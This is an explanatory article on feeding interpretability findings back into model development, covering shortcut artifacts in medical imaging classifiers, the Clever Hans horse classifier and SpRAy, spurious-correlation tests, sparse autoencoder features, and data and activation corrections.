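# Using interpretability findings to improve machine learning models: data, architecture, hyperparameters and interpretability by design

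## What feeding explanations back into development means

Interpretability research tries to establish what a trained machine learning model relies on when it produces an answer. Most of its methods are for inspecting finished models, but developers can also use the findings to change a model. In this feedback loop, they explain a trained model, change its data, design or training based on what they found, then retrain it and test it again.

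In a simple case, a network learns to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays taken at two hospitals, one of which treats far more pneumonia patients. Staff place a metal letter on the detector to mark the patient's left or right side, and the letters look different at each hospital. An explanation shows that the network's pneumonia score depends on the letter. The developers rebalance the training images so that the letter no longer predicts the disease, retrain the network and test it on images from a third hospital.

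*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) works through most of these steps with 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gives 0.5. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. When the researchers built a training set in which both hospitals had a pneumonia rate of 5 percent, they found no clear difference between the network's performance in Indiana and at the two hospitals.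 However, the Indiana images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so they could easily have missed a moderate gap.

The heatmaps that picked out the metal letters explained a second network, trained to identify the hospital, and nobody showed that the pneumonia network used the same letters. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, explained the diagnostic networks themselves. Their heatmaps often highlighted the letters. When they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell for the positive image and rose for the negative one, by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Finding the fault was easier than getting better data. Networks trained on a second dataset, with sick and healthy patients from a single Spanish region, still did much worse on outside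 images than on images from that dataset.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. An artifact is a concrete shortcut in the input, such as the metal letter, a watermark or a ruler beside a skin lesion.

### Kinds of explanation

DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps are attribution maps, which score each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to the output. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (Beckh, Müller and colleagues, 2021) points out that such maps show where the model placed importance but not why. For example, *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) examined networks that estimate a child's bone age from hand X-rays and found that they relied on the letter "L" beside the hand. The images show all hands at a similar size, so the letter appears larger next to a small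 child's hand, and its size indicates the child's age. A heatmap could highlight the letter, but the developer would still have to work out that its size mattered.

Concept methods search a network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from its input. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. To find the direction for "band-aid" in a network that classifies skin lesions, a researcher collects images with and without band-aids and fits a linear classifier that separates their activations. The classifier's weights form a vector **h**. For a new image **x** with activations **a**(**x**), the product **h**ᵀ**a**(**x**) measures how strongly the concept is present. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, rank a whole dataset by this score and pass the top images to human annotators, who can then find the remaining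 band-aids without going through every picture. For the bone-age networks, the 2023 team found the "L" by viewing the concepts the network had learned, while clustering the attribution maps produced no group of images that revealed it.

The small classifier in the band-aid example is a probe, which detects a concept from a network's internal activations. A probe on a language model might identify whether a prompt asks for medical advice. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A linear probe can also learn the wrong direction, because it picks up whatever helps separate the two sets of examples, including features unrelated to the concept.

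Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need someone to name the concept beforehand. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many, where a feature is a direction or unit that stands for a concept. Single neurons are poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and several neurons may share one concept. One SAE feature of a language model, by contrast, might be active almost only on legal boilerplate. A person or program labels each feature afterwards by examining the inputs on which it is active.

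A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a step of the computation. In an X-ray classifier, it might run from units that respond to bright straight strokes, through a unit that responds to the shape of an "L", to the output for pneumonia. The circuit would show how the letter affects the diagnosis, whereas an attribution map would only highlight the letter. Work on language models mostly uses these internal methods. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Huang, Zhang and Wong (2026) criticize earlier reviews for treating these methods as an observational science. They organize their own survey around finding the component behind a behavior and then intervening on it.

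All of these are post-hoc explanations of a model's behavior, produced by a separate method after training. An inherently interpretable model is designed so that people can read its computation, which itself serves as the explanation. A small decision tree is the standard example. A more ambitious one is the concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then derives its answer from those alone. However, Beckh and colleagues note that a tree becomes less readable as it grows, and that even a simple model is hard to follow when its input features don't correspond to concepts people have.

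An explanation's plausibility is separate from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with the reasons people consider right, and faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computes. A heatmap that covers the lungs will look right to a radiologist even if the network relies on the metal letter. A heatmap that covers the letter will look absurd, but if it is faithful, it is what the developer needs. Faithfulness is much harder to check than plausibility, because checking it directly would require knowing the decision process that the explanation is supposed to uncover.

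Some published work confuses a plausible explanation with an accurate one. *Ovarian tumor diagnosis using deep convolutional neural networks* compares two ultrasound classifiers, one trained on the original images and one on copies without the measuring marks and annotations. The second classifier's heatmaps fell on the correct area more often, and the paper calls its classifications valid on that basis. This result is encouraging and makes the explanation more plausible, but it doesn't establish that the network uses the shape and texture of the tissue.

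### Where a finding can enter development

The usual classification of entry points comes from *Beyond Explaining*, a survey by Weber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2022). *IMPACTX*, by Apicella, Giugliano and colleagues (2025), restates it as four places: the data, the intermediate features, the loss and the gradient. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) includes the model itself in the same classification, so the count of four is not quite settled.

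Developers can change the data by making new examples or altering the mix of old ones. Zech and colleagues altered the mix when they equalized the pneumonia rates. Developers can also add counterexamples, which are training examples where the shortcut cue changes but the correct label stays the same, or remove the cue entirely. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, a classifier that recognizes frontal X-rays lost accuracy when the researchers deleted the text from the test images, while classifiers trained on images without text performed well.

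Intermediate features are the activations between input and output. With an artifact direction **h** in hand, a developer can shift them:

**a**′(**x**) = **a**(**x**) + γ(**x**)**h**

The number γ(**x**) sets how far to move each image. One variant moves every image to the average level of images without the artifact, which suppresses the cue while the model is in use, without retraining. The other moves every image to the level of images with the artifact during a short extra round of training. Because the cue is then present in every image, it no longer helps the network make predictions, and the network learns not to rely on it.

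The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, normally a measure of wrong answers. An explanation penalty adds a term to the loss that grows when the model relies on parts of the input marked as irrelevant. The gradient gives the adjustment to each weight in the network that would reduce the loss. Methods that modify the gradient leave the loss unchanged and use explanation scores to scale or mask these adjustments, so that some weights respond to an error more than others.

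Explanations can also inform architecture and hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer fixes before training, such as the learning rate. Beckh and colleagues treat the two as one stage at which knowledge can enter the pipeline, and they add that knowledge derived from explanations can return at any stage. *From Feature Attributions to Next-Generation Explainable AI* (Samek, 2024) gives an architectural example from Yeom and colleagues, who started from a network that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object and used relevance scores to decide which parts to remove. They obtained a smaller network for cats and dogs with only ten images per class. Explanations guide hyperparameter choices less directly. If attribution maps from successive checkpoints showed that a network starts relying on the metal letter late in training, a developer might stop training earlier, but the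 maps would not show how much earlier to stop.

Weber and colleagues concluded that such methods can bring significant benefits, even for properties that are hard to measure, but that success varies with the model, the dataset and the explanation method. Pahde and colleagues (2023) found that the variation can be large. They added conspicuous text to some training images of one class of skin lesion, trained three networks on the dataset, and then added the text to every test image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on those test images.

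| Network | No correction | Penalty on relying on the text | Text direction added to all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 19.1 | 32.4 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 35.6 | 75.7 | 45.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 30.2 | 65.9 | 79.4 |

Which correction method works better depends on the network, and VGG-16 hardly recovers with either. The researchers retrained only the last layers, which they think was too little for VGG-16 to learn a different strategy. A developer who had tried only one network would have been confident in the wrong conclusion about which method works.

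### Acting between training runs and inside training

The entry point does not determine who or what acts on the explanation. In the X-ray loop, a person saw the letter, knew that it had no medical meaning, and changed the data before the next run. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bhattacharya and colleagues studied this approach with 70 healthcare professionals. Each participant saw one of three dashboards, edited the training data in response, and retrained the model. One dashboard described the dataset and its quality problems, another showed which features influenced the model's predictions, and the third combined the two. The combined dashboard led to significantly higher accuracy after retraining, although *Beyond Proxy Metrics* warns that rankings are fragile when the explanation types overlap, as they do here.

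The alternative is to compute an explanation score and feed it into training with nobody looking at it. The IMPACTX method of Apicella and colleagues works like this. An ordinary image classifier learns its task first. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, then produces a map for the correct class of every training image. In a second stage an added branch learns to reproduce these maps, and its internal code **z** goes to a new final classifier together with the features of the original network. The loss is

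L = CE + λ · MSE

where CE measures the error in the predicted class, MSE the error in the reproduced map, and λ the weight of the second against the first. Accuracy rose for all three networks that the team tried, on three standard image datasets.

This arrangement includes no one who could object to a cue. If the first classifier relies on a watermark, its maps highlight the watermark, and the second stage trains the new branch to reproduce those maps. Higher accuracy on ordinary test images wouldn't rule out the problem, because those images would carry the same watermarks.

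Data changes can be automatic too. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) joins training, explanation and the creation of new examples in a closed loop, using attribution maps to determine how to alter each image. Many practical systems combine automatic steps with human judgment. In *Reveal to Revise*, the person's only contribution is to decide that band-aids are irrelevant to diagnosing skin cancer, a judgment that fully automatic methods cannot make. Software then finds and outlines the band-aids, and a penalty uses those outlines at every training step.

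### Robustness and interpretability as separate results

To find out whether a changed model is more robust, meaning that its performance holds up when conditions change, developers have to test it on data where the shortcut fails. A common measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any subgroup defined by a combination of label and shortcut cue. A new attribution map can't replace this test. When Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG-16 for three real artifacts in succession, the share of attribution that fell on band-aids dropped from 45.5 to 15.7 percent, but accuracy on test images with an inserted band-aid rose only from 71.5 to 74.5 percent. For EfficientNet-B0, the accuracy in the table rose from 30.2 to 79.4 percent, even though the share of attribution on the inserted text did not fall (it went from 63.9 to 65.6 percent).

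Removing a known shortcut doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the right cue. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) reports that, in artificial learning problems, small numbers of counterexamples, up to about 1 percent of the training data, made models switch from one weak cue to another. Testing a model at a new hospital can also fail to expose a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in outside images, so a shortcut based on either could still work there and be mistaken for medical skill.

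The change does not by itself make the model interpretable. A pneumonia network that no longer uses the metal letter still has millions of weights, and a developer who wants to know what it relies on now must run the attribution method again. Apicella and colleagues describe IMPACTX as self-explanatory because the finished model outputs a map along with its answer. But the final classifier computes the answer from the code **z** and the network's other features, while the map is a by-product of **z** that plays no part in that computation. The map may be accurate, but it still needs the same check for faithfulness as a map from an outside method, which a model readable by design would not need.

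## Turning an explanation into a finding that can be acted on

An explanation gives a developer a hypothesis about a model, and the hypothesis may be wrong. To check it, the developer collects explanations over many examples, groups the similar ones and identifies a cue the model may rely on. They then add and remove the cue and measure how the output changes. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues followed these steps with an image classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019).

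### The horse classifier

The classifier was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarizes small patches of an image as one long list of numbers and applies a linear classifier to the list. The team trained it on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object, and compared it with a deep neural network. The two had similar average precision on horses, a measure that is high when a model ranks images with a horse above images without one. The Fisher vector model scored 80.5 percent and the network 81.6 percent. But about a fifth of the horse images, in both the training and test data, had a copyright tag near the bottom edge, so relying on the tag did not lower a model's test score.

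To explain individual answers, the team used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that starts from the output score and passes it backward through the model. Each unit *j* divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what each input *i* contributed, z_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i z_ij) R_j

The pixel scores add up to the original output. Relevance fell on the horse and rider for the network, but for the Fisher vector model it fell mostly on the lower left corner, where the tag was.

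The team noticed this by looking at individual maps, which is too slow for a whole dataset. They therefore built Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps for one class into groups:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell, so that maps of different shapes become comparable.
3. Link each map to the maps most similar to it. For *n* images, the team used the log(*n*) nearest neighbors. The links form a matrix W, with a 1 where two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere. If D is the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links, the graph Laplacian is L = D − W.
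4. Compute the eigenvalues of L. There is one eigenvalue of exactly zero for every group that has no links to the rest. Real groups usually have a few stray links between them, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero, and a sudden jump to larger values (an eigengap) indicates how many groups there are.
5. Look at the maps and images in each group.

The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector model's horse maps jumped after the third and again after the fourth. The four groups corresponded to recognizing a horse by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other riding equipment, by the tag in upright photographs, and by the tag in wide ones. The team found only one main group when they clustered the photographs themselves or the network's maps, so the four groups reflected how the Fisher vector model used the photographs and could not have been found by looking at the photographs alone.

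The tag formed two groups because the grid records where relevance falls, not what the image shows there. Recording only location works well for a tag that always sits in the same corner. A cue that moves around the image is probably harder to find, which may be why clustering the attribution maps did not reveal the letter "L" in the bone-age networks of Pahde and colleagues.

Since the team already knew about the tag, the horse result only confirmed that SpRAy could recover it. SpRAy found something new in the deep network, which everyone had assumed to be the sounder model. The network's maps for aeroplanes split into distinct groups, and in one of them the relevance lay along the top and bottom borders. The network accepts only square images, so the team had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels, which produced smooth strips of blue around planes in flight. The team had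 inspected maps from all 20 classes by hand without noticing this pattern. The later paper *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) applies SpRAy to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It scores how cleanly the groups in each class separate, which helps a developer decide which classes to look at first.

### Adding and removing the cue

When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector model no longer detected a horse, which showed that it needed the tag to recognize that photograph. The network's prediction did not change. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model detected a horse, so the tag could produce that answer with no horse present. Because a few edited pictures might be unusual, the team also compared horse photographs with and without the tag across the test set. The Fisher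 vector model detected a considerably larger share of the horses in the tagged photographs, while the network was largely unaffected.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the insertion test into a number. For a cue *c* and the class *j* that it goes with, their spurious score is

SC = P(the model predicts *j* after *c* is added, given that it did not predict *j* before)

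A score of 0.9 for the tag and "horse" would mean that adding the tag turns nine out of ten other answers into "horse". A model counted as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and cue tested. These thresholds separate the two groups clearly, but they leave out models that rely only partly on a cue.

The aeroplane network was probably one of those, because most of its relevance still fell on the planes. To test it, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the images square in other ways. Mirroring them at the border, cropping them, or padding them with random noise all lowered the average aeroplane score, and noise lowered it most. This drop alone could mean that the network performs badly on images with unfamiliar borders. But on images labeled as something other than an aeroplane, padding with a plain sky-like color raised the aeroplane score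 compared with noise, mirroring or cropping. The effect was larger in the roughly 3,800 wide images, which need strips at the top and bottom, than in the roughly 900 upright ones. A learned link between smooth strips of sky and aeroplanes explains this pattern, whereas a general problem with unfamiliar borders would not.

### Cues that nobody suspects

A developer can run an insertion test only if they know what to insert. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help developers who don't know this. They trained models to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, detect arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognize dog breeds. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of one class. They then used the spurious score to confirm that the models trained on these images relied on the cue and that normal models did not.

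They then tested three kinds of explanation. Four of the methods produced attribution maps. TCAV, a concept method, measures how strongly the score for a class depends on a concept the user defines with examples. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on the model's prediction for a test image.

To evaluate the attribution maps, the researchers used images with the tag and measured each map's structural similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Identical maps score 1. The researchers regard values above 0.75 as high and values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. In the table, "relies" refers to the model that used the tag and "ignores" to the normal model.

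| Method | Bone age: relies | Bone age: ignores | Knee: relies | Knee: ignores | Dogs: relies | Dogs: ignores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The attribution maps highlight the tag whether or not the model relies on it. On dog breeds, the plain gradient map resembled the ideal map slightly more for the model that ignored the tag. A developer who saw a bright tag in that map could hardly have told which of the two models they had. TCAV did better on the tag and was less prone to false alarms. Neither the attribution maps nor TCAV gave a reliable signal for the blurred background, even though the researchers knew what to look for.

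To simulate a developer who does not suspect the cue, the researchers explained only images without the cue and compared the spurious model with the normal one. For models trained with the tag, Guided Backprop gave maps that were moderately to highly similar to the normal model's (0.64 to 0.75). The other three methods gave less similar maps (0.32 to 0.42), but a developer normally has only one model and cannot make this comparison, and a map of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag. When the tag was not among the concepts tested with TCAV, the scores for the other concepts did not differ significantly between the two models. Influence functions ranked tagged training images higher when the test image also had a tag, so someone would again have to pick the right image.

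The team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend it for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some TCAV scores, some influential training images, and a control group saw only the predictions. In half of the conditions, the researchers warned participants about possible spurious cues.

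Without the warning, the median rating for the spurious model was 3 with each kind of explanation and 4 in the control group. The explanations made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3. With the warning, the median rating for the spurious model fell to 2 among people who saw TCAV scores, but stayed at 3 for the other two kinds of explanation and at 4 for the control group. Most people who saw a heatmap failed to reject the model even when they knew about the cue.

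These results imply that explanations are better at confirming a suspicion than at discovering an unknown cue. SpRAy did discover the padding, but Lapuschkin and colleagues explained images that contained it and compared the maps of a whole class, whereas Adebayo and colleagues deliberately withheld images with the cue. A developer who explains the training data will usually have images with the cue, but the cue must also be common enough to form a group and visible enough for a person to recognize. One success is also little evidence of how many cues SpRAy misses. The question is still open, because *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic assessment of some explanation methods and proposes a way to compare all types of them on unknown cues.

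The experiments covered only images. For text classifiers, Adebayo and colleagues cite Bastings and colleagues, who found that the best attribution method depends on the task and the shortcut. For visible cues, Adebayo and colleagues advise explaining inputs that contain the suspected cue and computing the explanation for the class associated with it. A developer who explains the wrong class, or picks images without the cue, could get a map with no sign of the cue and dismiss a correct suspicion.

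### Features inside language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) appears better suited to finding unknown cues, because a developer could look through its features for one that should not matter to the task. This works only if the features are properties of the language model and not of the particular SAE that someone trained.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested how much an SAE's features depend on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on activations from three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens (pieces of text), and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Every SAE feature has two directions, one the encoder uses to detect it and one the decoder uses to write it back. The researchers paired the features of the two SAEs one to one, separately for each kind of direction. They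 counted a feature as recovered if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in each. The table shows the percentage of recovered features for two SAE designs on the language model Gemma-2-2B.

| Training tokens | ReLU design | BatchTopK design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4 | 2.2 |
| 25 million | 41.1 | 16.9 |
| 50 million | 47.3 | 28.9 |

The smaller SAEs reproduced the model's activations almost as well as the reference SAE, so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the difference. A looser matching criterion also makes the SAEs look more alike. For the BatchTopK design at 5 million tokens, the two pairings agreed on a partner for 66.6 percent of features, but the partners could mean different things. In one moderately similar pair, the smaller SAE's feature responded to words about cancer and other medical topics, while its partner in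 the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the data but not the random seed, which fixes an SAE's starting weights, so their results don't show how well two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens would agree. They cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features carry little information for reconstruction or prediction, but together span spaces that do recur. A feature that appears in only one SAE is a poor reason to retrain a language model, but if Gerasimov and colleagues are right, a developer might rely on a group of related features even where the individual features change from run to run.

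A recurring feature may not represent what its label suggests. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 138 studies, makes this point and cites a control experiment by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on language models with randomized weights, which had learned nothing. In several settings, the standard interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models, so a high score does not establish that a feature reflects something the model learned.

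The survey also compares SAEs with simpler methods, with mixed results. To make a language model answer in a chosen language, a researcher can average its activations on texts in that language, subtract the average for other texts, and add the difference to the model's activations. On a benchmark by Gurgurov and colleagues, this scored 84.5, while the same approach with SAE features scored 42.3. The gap is large, although the two methods acted on different layers, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. In classification, some studies found that SAE features beat ordinary probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probe use all the words in a text instead of only the last, SAE features pooled over the text lost much of their advantage.

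Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known. They see a better case for SAEs in exploration, where the same list of features can serve many questions. In the feedback loop, an SAE would then supply hypotheses that other methods have to test.

The equivalent of erasing a tag is to change the feature inside the model, and it needs some care. An SAE turns an activation **h** into feature values **z**, and its decoder matrix D turns them back into an approximation of **h**. If a researcher edits the values to **z**′ and feeds the new approximation into the model, everything the SAE failed to capture also disappears, and the output may change for that reason alone. The remedy is to add only the difference:

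**h**′ = **h** + D(**z**′ − **z**)

With this formula, an edit that changes nothing returns exactly the original activation. A strong edit may still push the model into a state that never occurs naturally, so researchers compare it with random edits of the same size.

### The minimum evidence before changing a model

Before changing a model, a developer should have an intervention that affects the output, a check on examples not used to form the hypothesis, and a test that rules out a rival hypothesis. Retraining is expensive, and a wrong diagnosis can lead the developer to remove useful data while leaving the real shortcut in place.

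The intervention should have a control, because almost any edit disturbs a model a little. As a control for swapping the metal letters, DeGrave and colleagues swapped random patches of the same size. In the horse case, the deep network served a similar purpose. Its predictions did not change on the same edited photographs, so the editing itself had not made the horses hard to recognize.

Testing an explanation on held-out examples helps show whether a pattern exists beyond the examples the developer first examined. Lapuschkin and colleagues formed their padding hypothesis on aeroplane images and then tested it on non-aeroplane images. For language models, the check should include new prompts. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that the same intervention on Gemma-2-2B improved sentiment classification by 37.2 points with one prompt template and by 3.0 points with another. A developer who had tried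 only the first template would have greatly overestimated the effect. An SAE feature's label should also predict when the feature is active on unseen text, including text that almost fits the label. For example, a feature labelled "medical advice" should stay inactive on a lesson about the history of medicine.

Rival hypotheses are easy to overlook because cues tend to occur together. Both models did better on horse photographs that included a hurdle. They could have relied on the hurdle itself, or on the unusually tall and narrow outline of jumping horses, which often face the camera in mid-air. The network's LRP maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees but not the hurdles, so the team concluded that only the Fisher vector model used hurdles. This is plausible, but erasing the hurdles from the photographs would have given stronger evidence than attribution maps. If a developer had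 removed hurdle photographs to correct the network, they might have discarded good examples of horses to fix a problem it didn't have.

Even a successful intervention can support the wrong account of what happens inside a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with an example based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues. Suppose an activation has three numbers and the output is the sum of the second and third. Input A gives (2, 0, 1) and input B gives (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. The first number differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output but is zero for both inputs, so the difference in output comes entirely from the third.

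Now a researcher suspects the direction **v** = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and copies A's component along it into B:

**h**′_B = **h**_B + **v****v**ᵀ(**h**_A − **h**_B) = (1, 1, 0)

The output for B becomes 1, the same as for A, although the third number, which the model normally uses, has not changed. The test appears to confirm the suspicion, but the edit took a signal from a number that the model ignores and wrote it into one that is normally inactive. Testing the two parts of **v** separately would reveal the mistake, because changing the first number alone has no effect, and the second never differs between the inputs. The direction could still be useful to someone who only wants to control the output, but a developer who used it to decide which training examples to change would be looking for the wrong thing.

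## Changing the training data of a classifier

Once a developer has confirmed that a classifier relies on a cue as a shortcut, they can change the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label. They can remove the cue, add it to every class, randomize it, generate counterexamples, or give some examples more weight. A sensible-looking correction can still leave much of the correlation in place, so it helps to first count how many images in each class contain the cue.

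### What each correction does to the correlation

Suppose a training set has 500 positive and 500 negative X-rays, and a marker appears in 450 of the positive images and 50 of the negative ones. The probability that an image is positive is 450/500 = 0.9 if it has the marker and 50/500 = 0.1 if it doesn't. The marker stops being useful to the classifier when these two probabilities are equal, or when all or none of the images have it.

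| Change to the training set | Marked images (positive / negative) | Unmarked images (positive / negative) | P(positive given marker) | P(positive given no marker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 450 / 50 | 50 / 450 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Delete all marked images | 0 / 0 | 50 / 450 | – | 0.1 |
| Add marker-free copies of all marked images | 450 / 50 | 500 / 500 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Paste the marker into copies of 400 unmarked negatives | 450 / 450 | 50 / 450 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
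| The same, plus marker-free copies of 400 marked positives | 450 / 450 | 450 / 450 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Erase the marker from every image | 0 / 0 | 500 / 500 | – | 0.5 |
| Paste the marker into every image | 500 / 500 | 0 / 0 | 0.5 | – |
| Decide by coin toss whether each image has the marker | about 250 / 250 | about 250 / 250 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A classifier can still use the marker to predict disease after the developer adds marker-free copies of all marked images, because the marked originals remain in the training set and 90 percent of them are positive. If the developer instead adds copies of 400 unmarked negatives with the marker pasted in, the probability that a marked image is positive falls to 0.5. But 90 percent of unmarked images are still negative, so the classifier can use the marker's absence instead. The developer has to correct both probabilities, for example by also adding copies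 of 400 marked positives with the marker erased.

Deleting the marked images requires no editing, but here it would discard half the dataset, including nine-tenths of the positive images. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* warns that deletion also removes useful features, which hurts most when data are scarce. Erasing the marker keeps the images, but if the edit leaves a smudge, the smudge will appear in 450 positive and 50 negative images, and the classifier can use it as it used the marker. Running the same edit on the unmarked images would put a smudge in every image, so the smudge would not help predict the label.

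Adding the cue to every class works for cues that are easy to reproduce but hard to erase, such as a watermark that covers part of the object. The pasted cue must look like the real one, or the classifier may learn to tell the two apart. Randomizing the cue works for properties that every image has in some form, such as background brightness. For cues that cannot be cut out or pasted in, such as an object's size, a developer can use a generative model to make counterexamples.

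Reweighting leaves no editing traces because it does not change the images. If the 50 marked negatives and the 50 unmarked positives each count nine times, all four groups have a weighted total of 450. However, the classifier still sees only 50 different marked negatives and may memorize them. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, add that each additional cue splits the data into smaller groups. With two classes and *k* cues that are either present or absent, there are 2^(*k*+1) groups, so three cues give 16, and reweighting cannot help if a group is empty.

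Reweighting also requires knowing which images contain the cue, and labeling them by hand is often impractical. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tests whether SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps, can provide these labels. SpRAy worked poorly when the cue was complex or the rare groups were very small, the cases where developers most need the labels.

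### Turning a person's corrections into counterexamples

A person who looks at an explanation can often tell that a cue is irrelevant but cannot say this to a classifier directly. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, convert such objections into training examples. Their method, CAIPI, builds on active learning, in which a program selects the unlabeled examples whose labels would help the classifier most. Each round has four steps:

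1. The program selects an example, and the classifier predicts its label.
2. LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model to the classifier's behavior around one input, picks out the words or pixels that mattered most.
3. A person checks the prediction and the explanation. If the prediction is wrong, they supply the right label. If it is right but the explanation highlights irrelevant parts, they mark those parts.
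4. For each marked part, the program makes *c* copies of the example in which that part is different and the label is the same. It adds them to the training data and retrains the classifier.

The program can replace the marked part with random values, a fixed alternative, or values from other examples of the same class. The last option may not remove a shortcut, because other examples of the class usually contain the same cue.

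A linear classifier shows why the copies help. It computes the score **w**ᵀφ(**x**) + b, where φ(**x**) lists the features of the input and **w** their weights. In a support vector machine, the examples of one class that lie closest to the decision boundary all have the same score. If two copies **x**₁ and **x**₂ are among them, then

**w**ᵀ(φ(**x**₁) − φ(**x**₂)) = 0

The copies differ only in the irrelevant feature, so its weight must be zero. Real data rarely meet this condition exactly, but the copies push the weight toward zero.

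Teso and Kersting tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They put a gray patch in a random corner of each picture. The shade of the patch depended on the class in the training images but was random in the test images. A small neural network reached 48 percent accuracy on the test images. Adding one counterexample with a randomly shaded patch for every training image raised accuracy to 82 percent, and adding more raised it above 85 percent.

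The researchers simulated the corrections rather than having people review all the images. They assumed that the corrections were complete and free of mistakes, so the 82 percent result shows what good corrections can achieve. Annotators who get tired and make mistakes may achieve less.

Another experiment shows that the classifier must also be able to learn the intended rule on its own. The classifiers were trained on images of 5 by 5 colored pixels, where two rules gave the same label for every image. The researchers corrected the explanations in favor of one rule, the intended one. This had little effect on a support vector machine that spreads its weight over many features, because it could satisfy the corrections and still use both rules. A version that favors a few features moved clearly toward the intended rule.

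The automatic loop in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* searches for regions whose removal pushes the prediction toward another class and fills them in. It cannot determine whether those regions should affect the prediction.

### Adding or suppressing the cue inside the network

A developer can also make the cue uninformative without editing the images, by shifting the network's activations along the artifact direction **h**. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced both versions of this shift as Class Artifact Compensation. If **h** has length 1 and **r** is the average activation of a set of reference images, the shifted activation of an image **x** is

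**a**′(**x**) = **a**(**x**) + **h**ᵀ(**r** − **a**(**x**)) **h**

Multiplying both sides by **h**ᵀ gives **h**ᵀ**a**′(**x**) = **h**ᵀ**r**, so the artifact now has the same strength in every image.

The augmentative form uses reference images with the artifact and a short extra round of training, which is like pasting the marker into every X-ray. The projective form uses reference images without the artifact, which is like erasing the marker from every X-ray. The projection becomes a permanent step in the finished network and needs little or no training.

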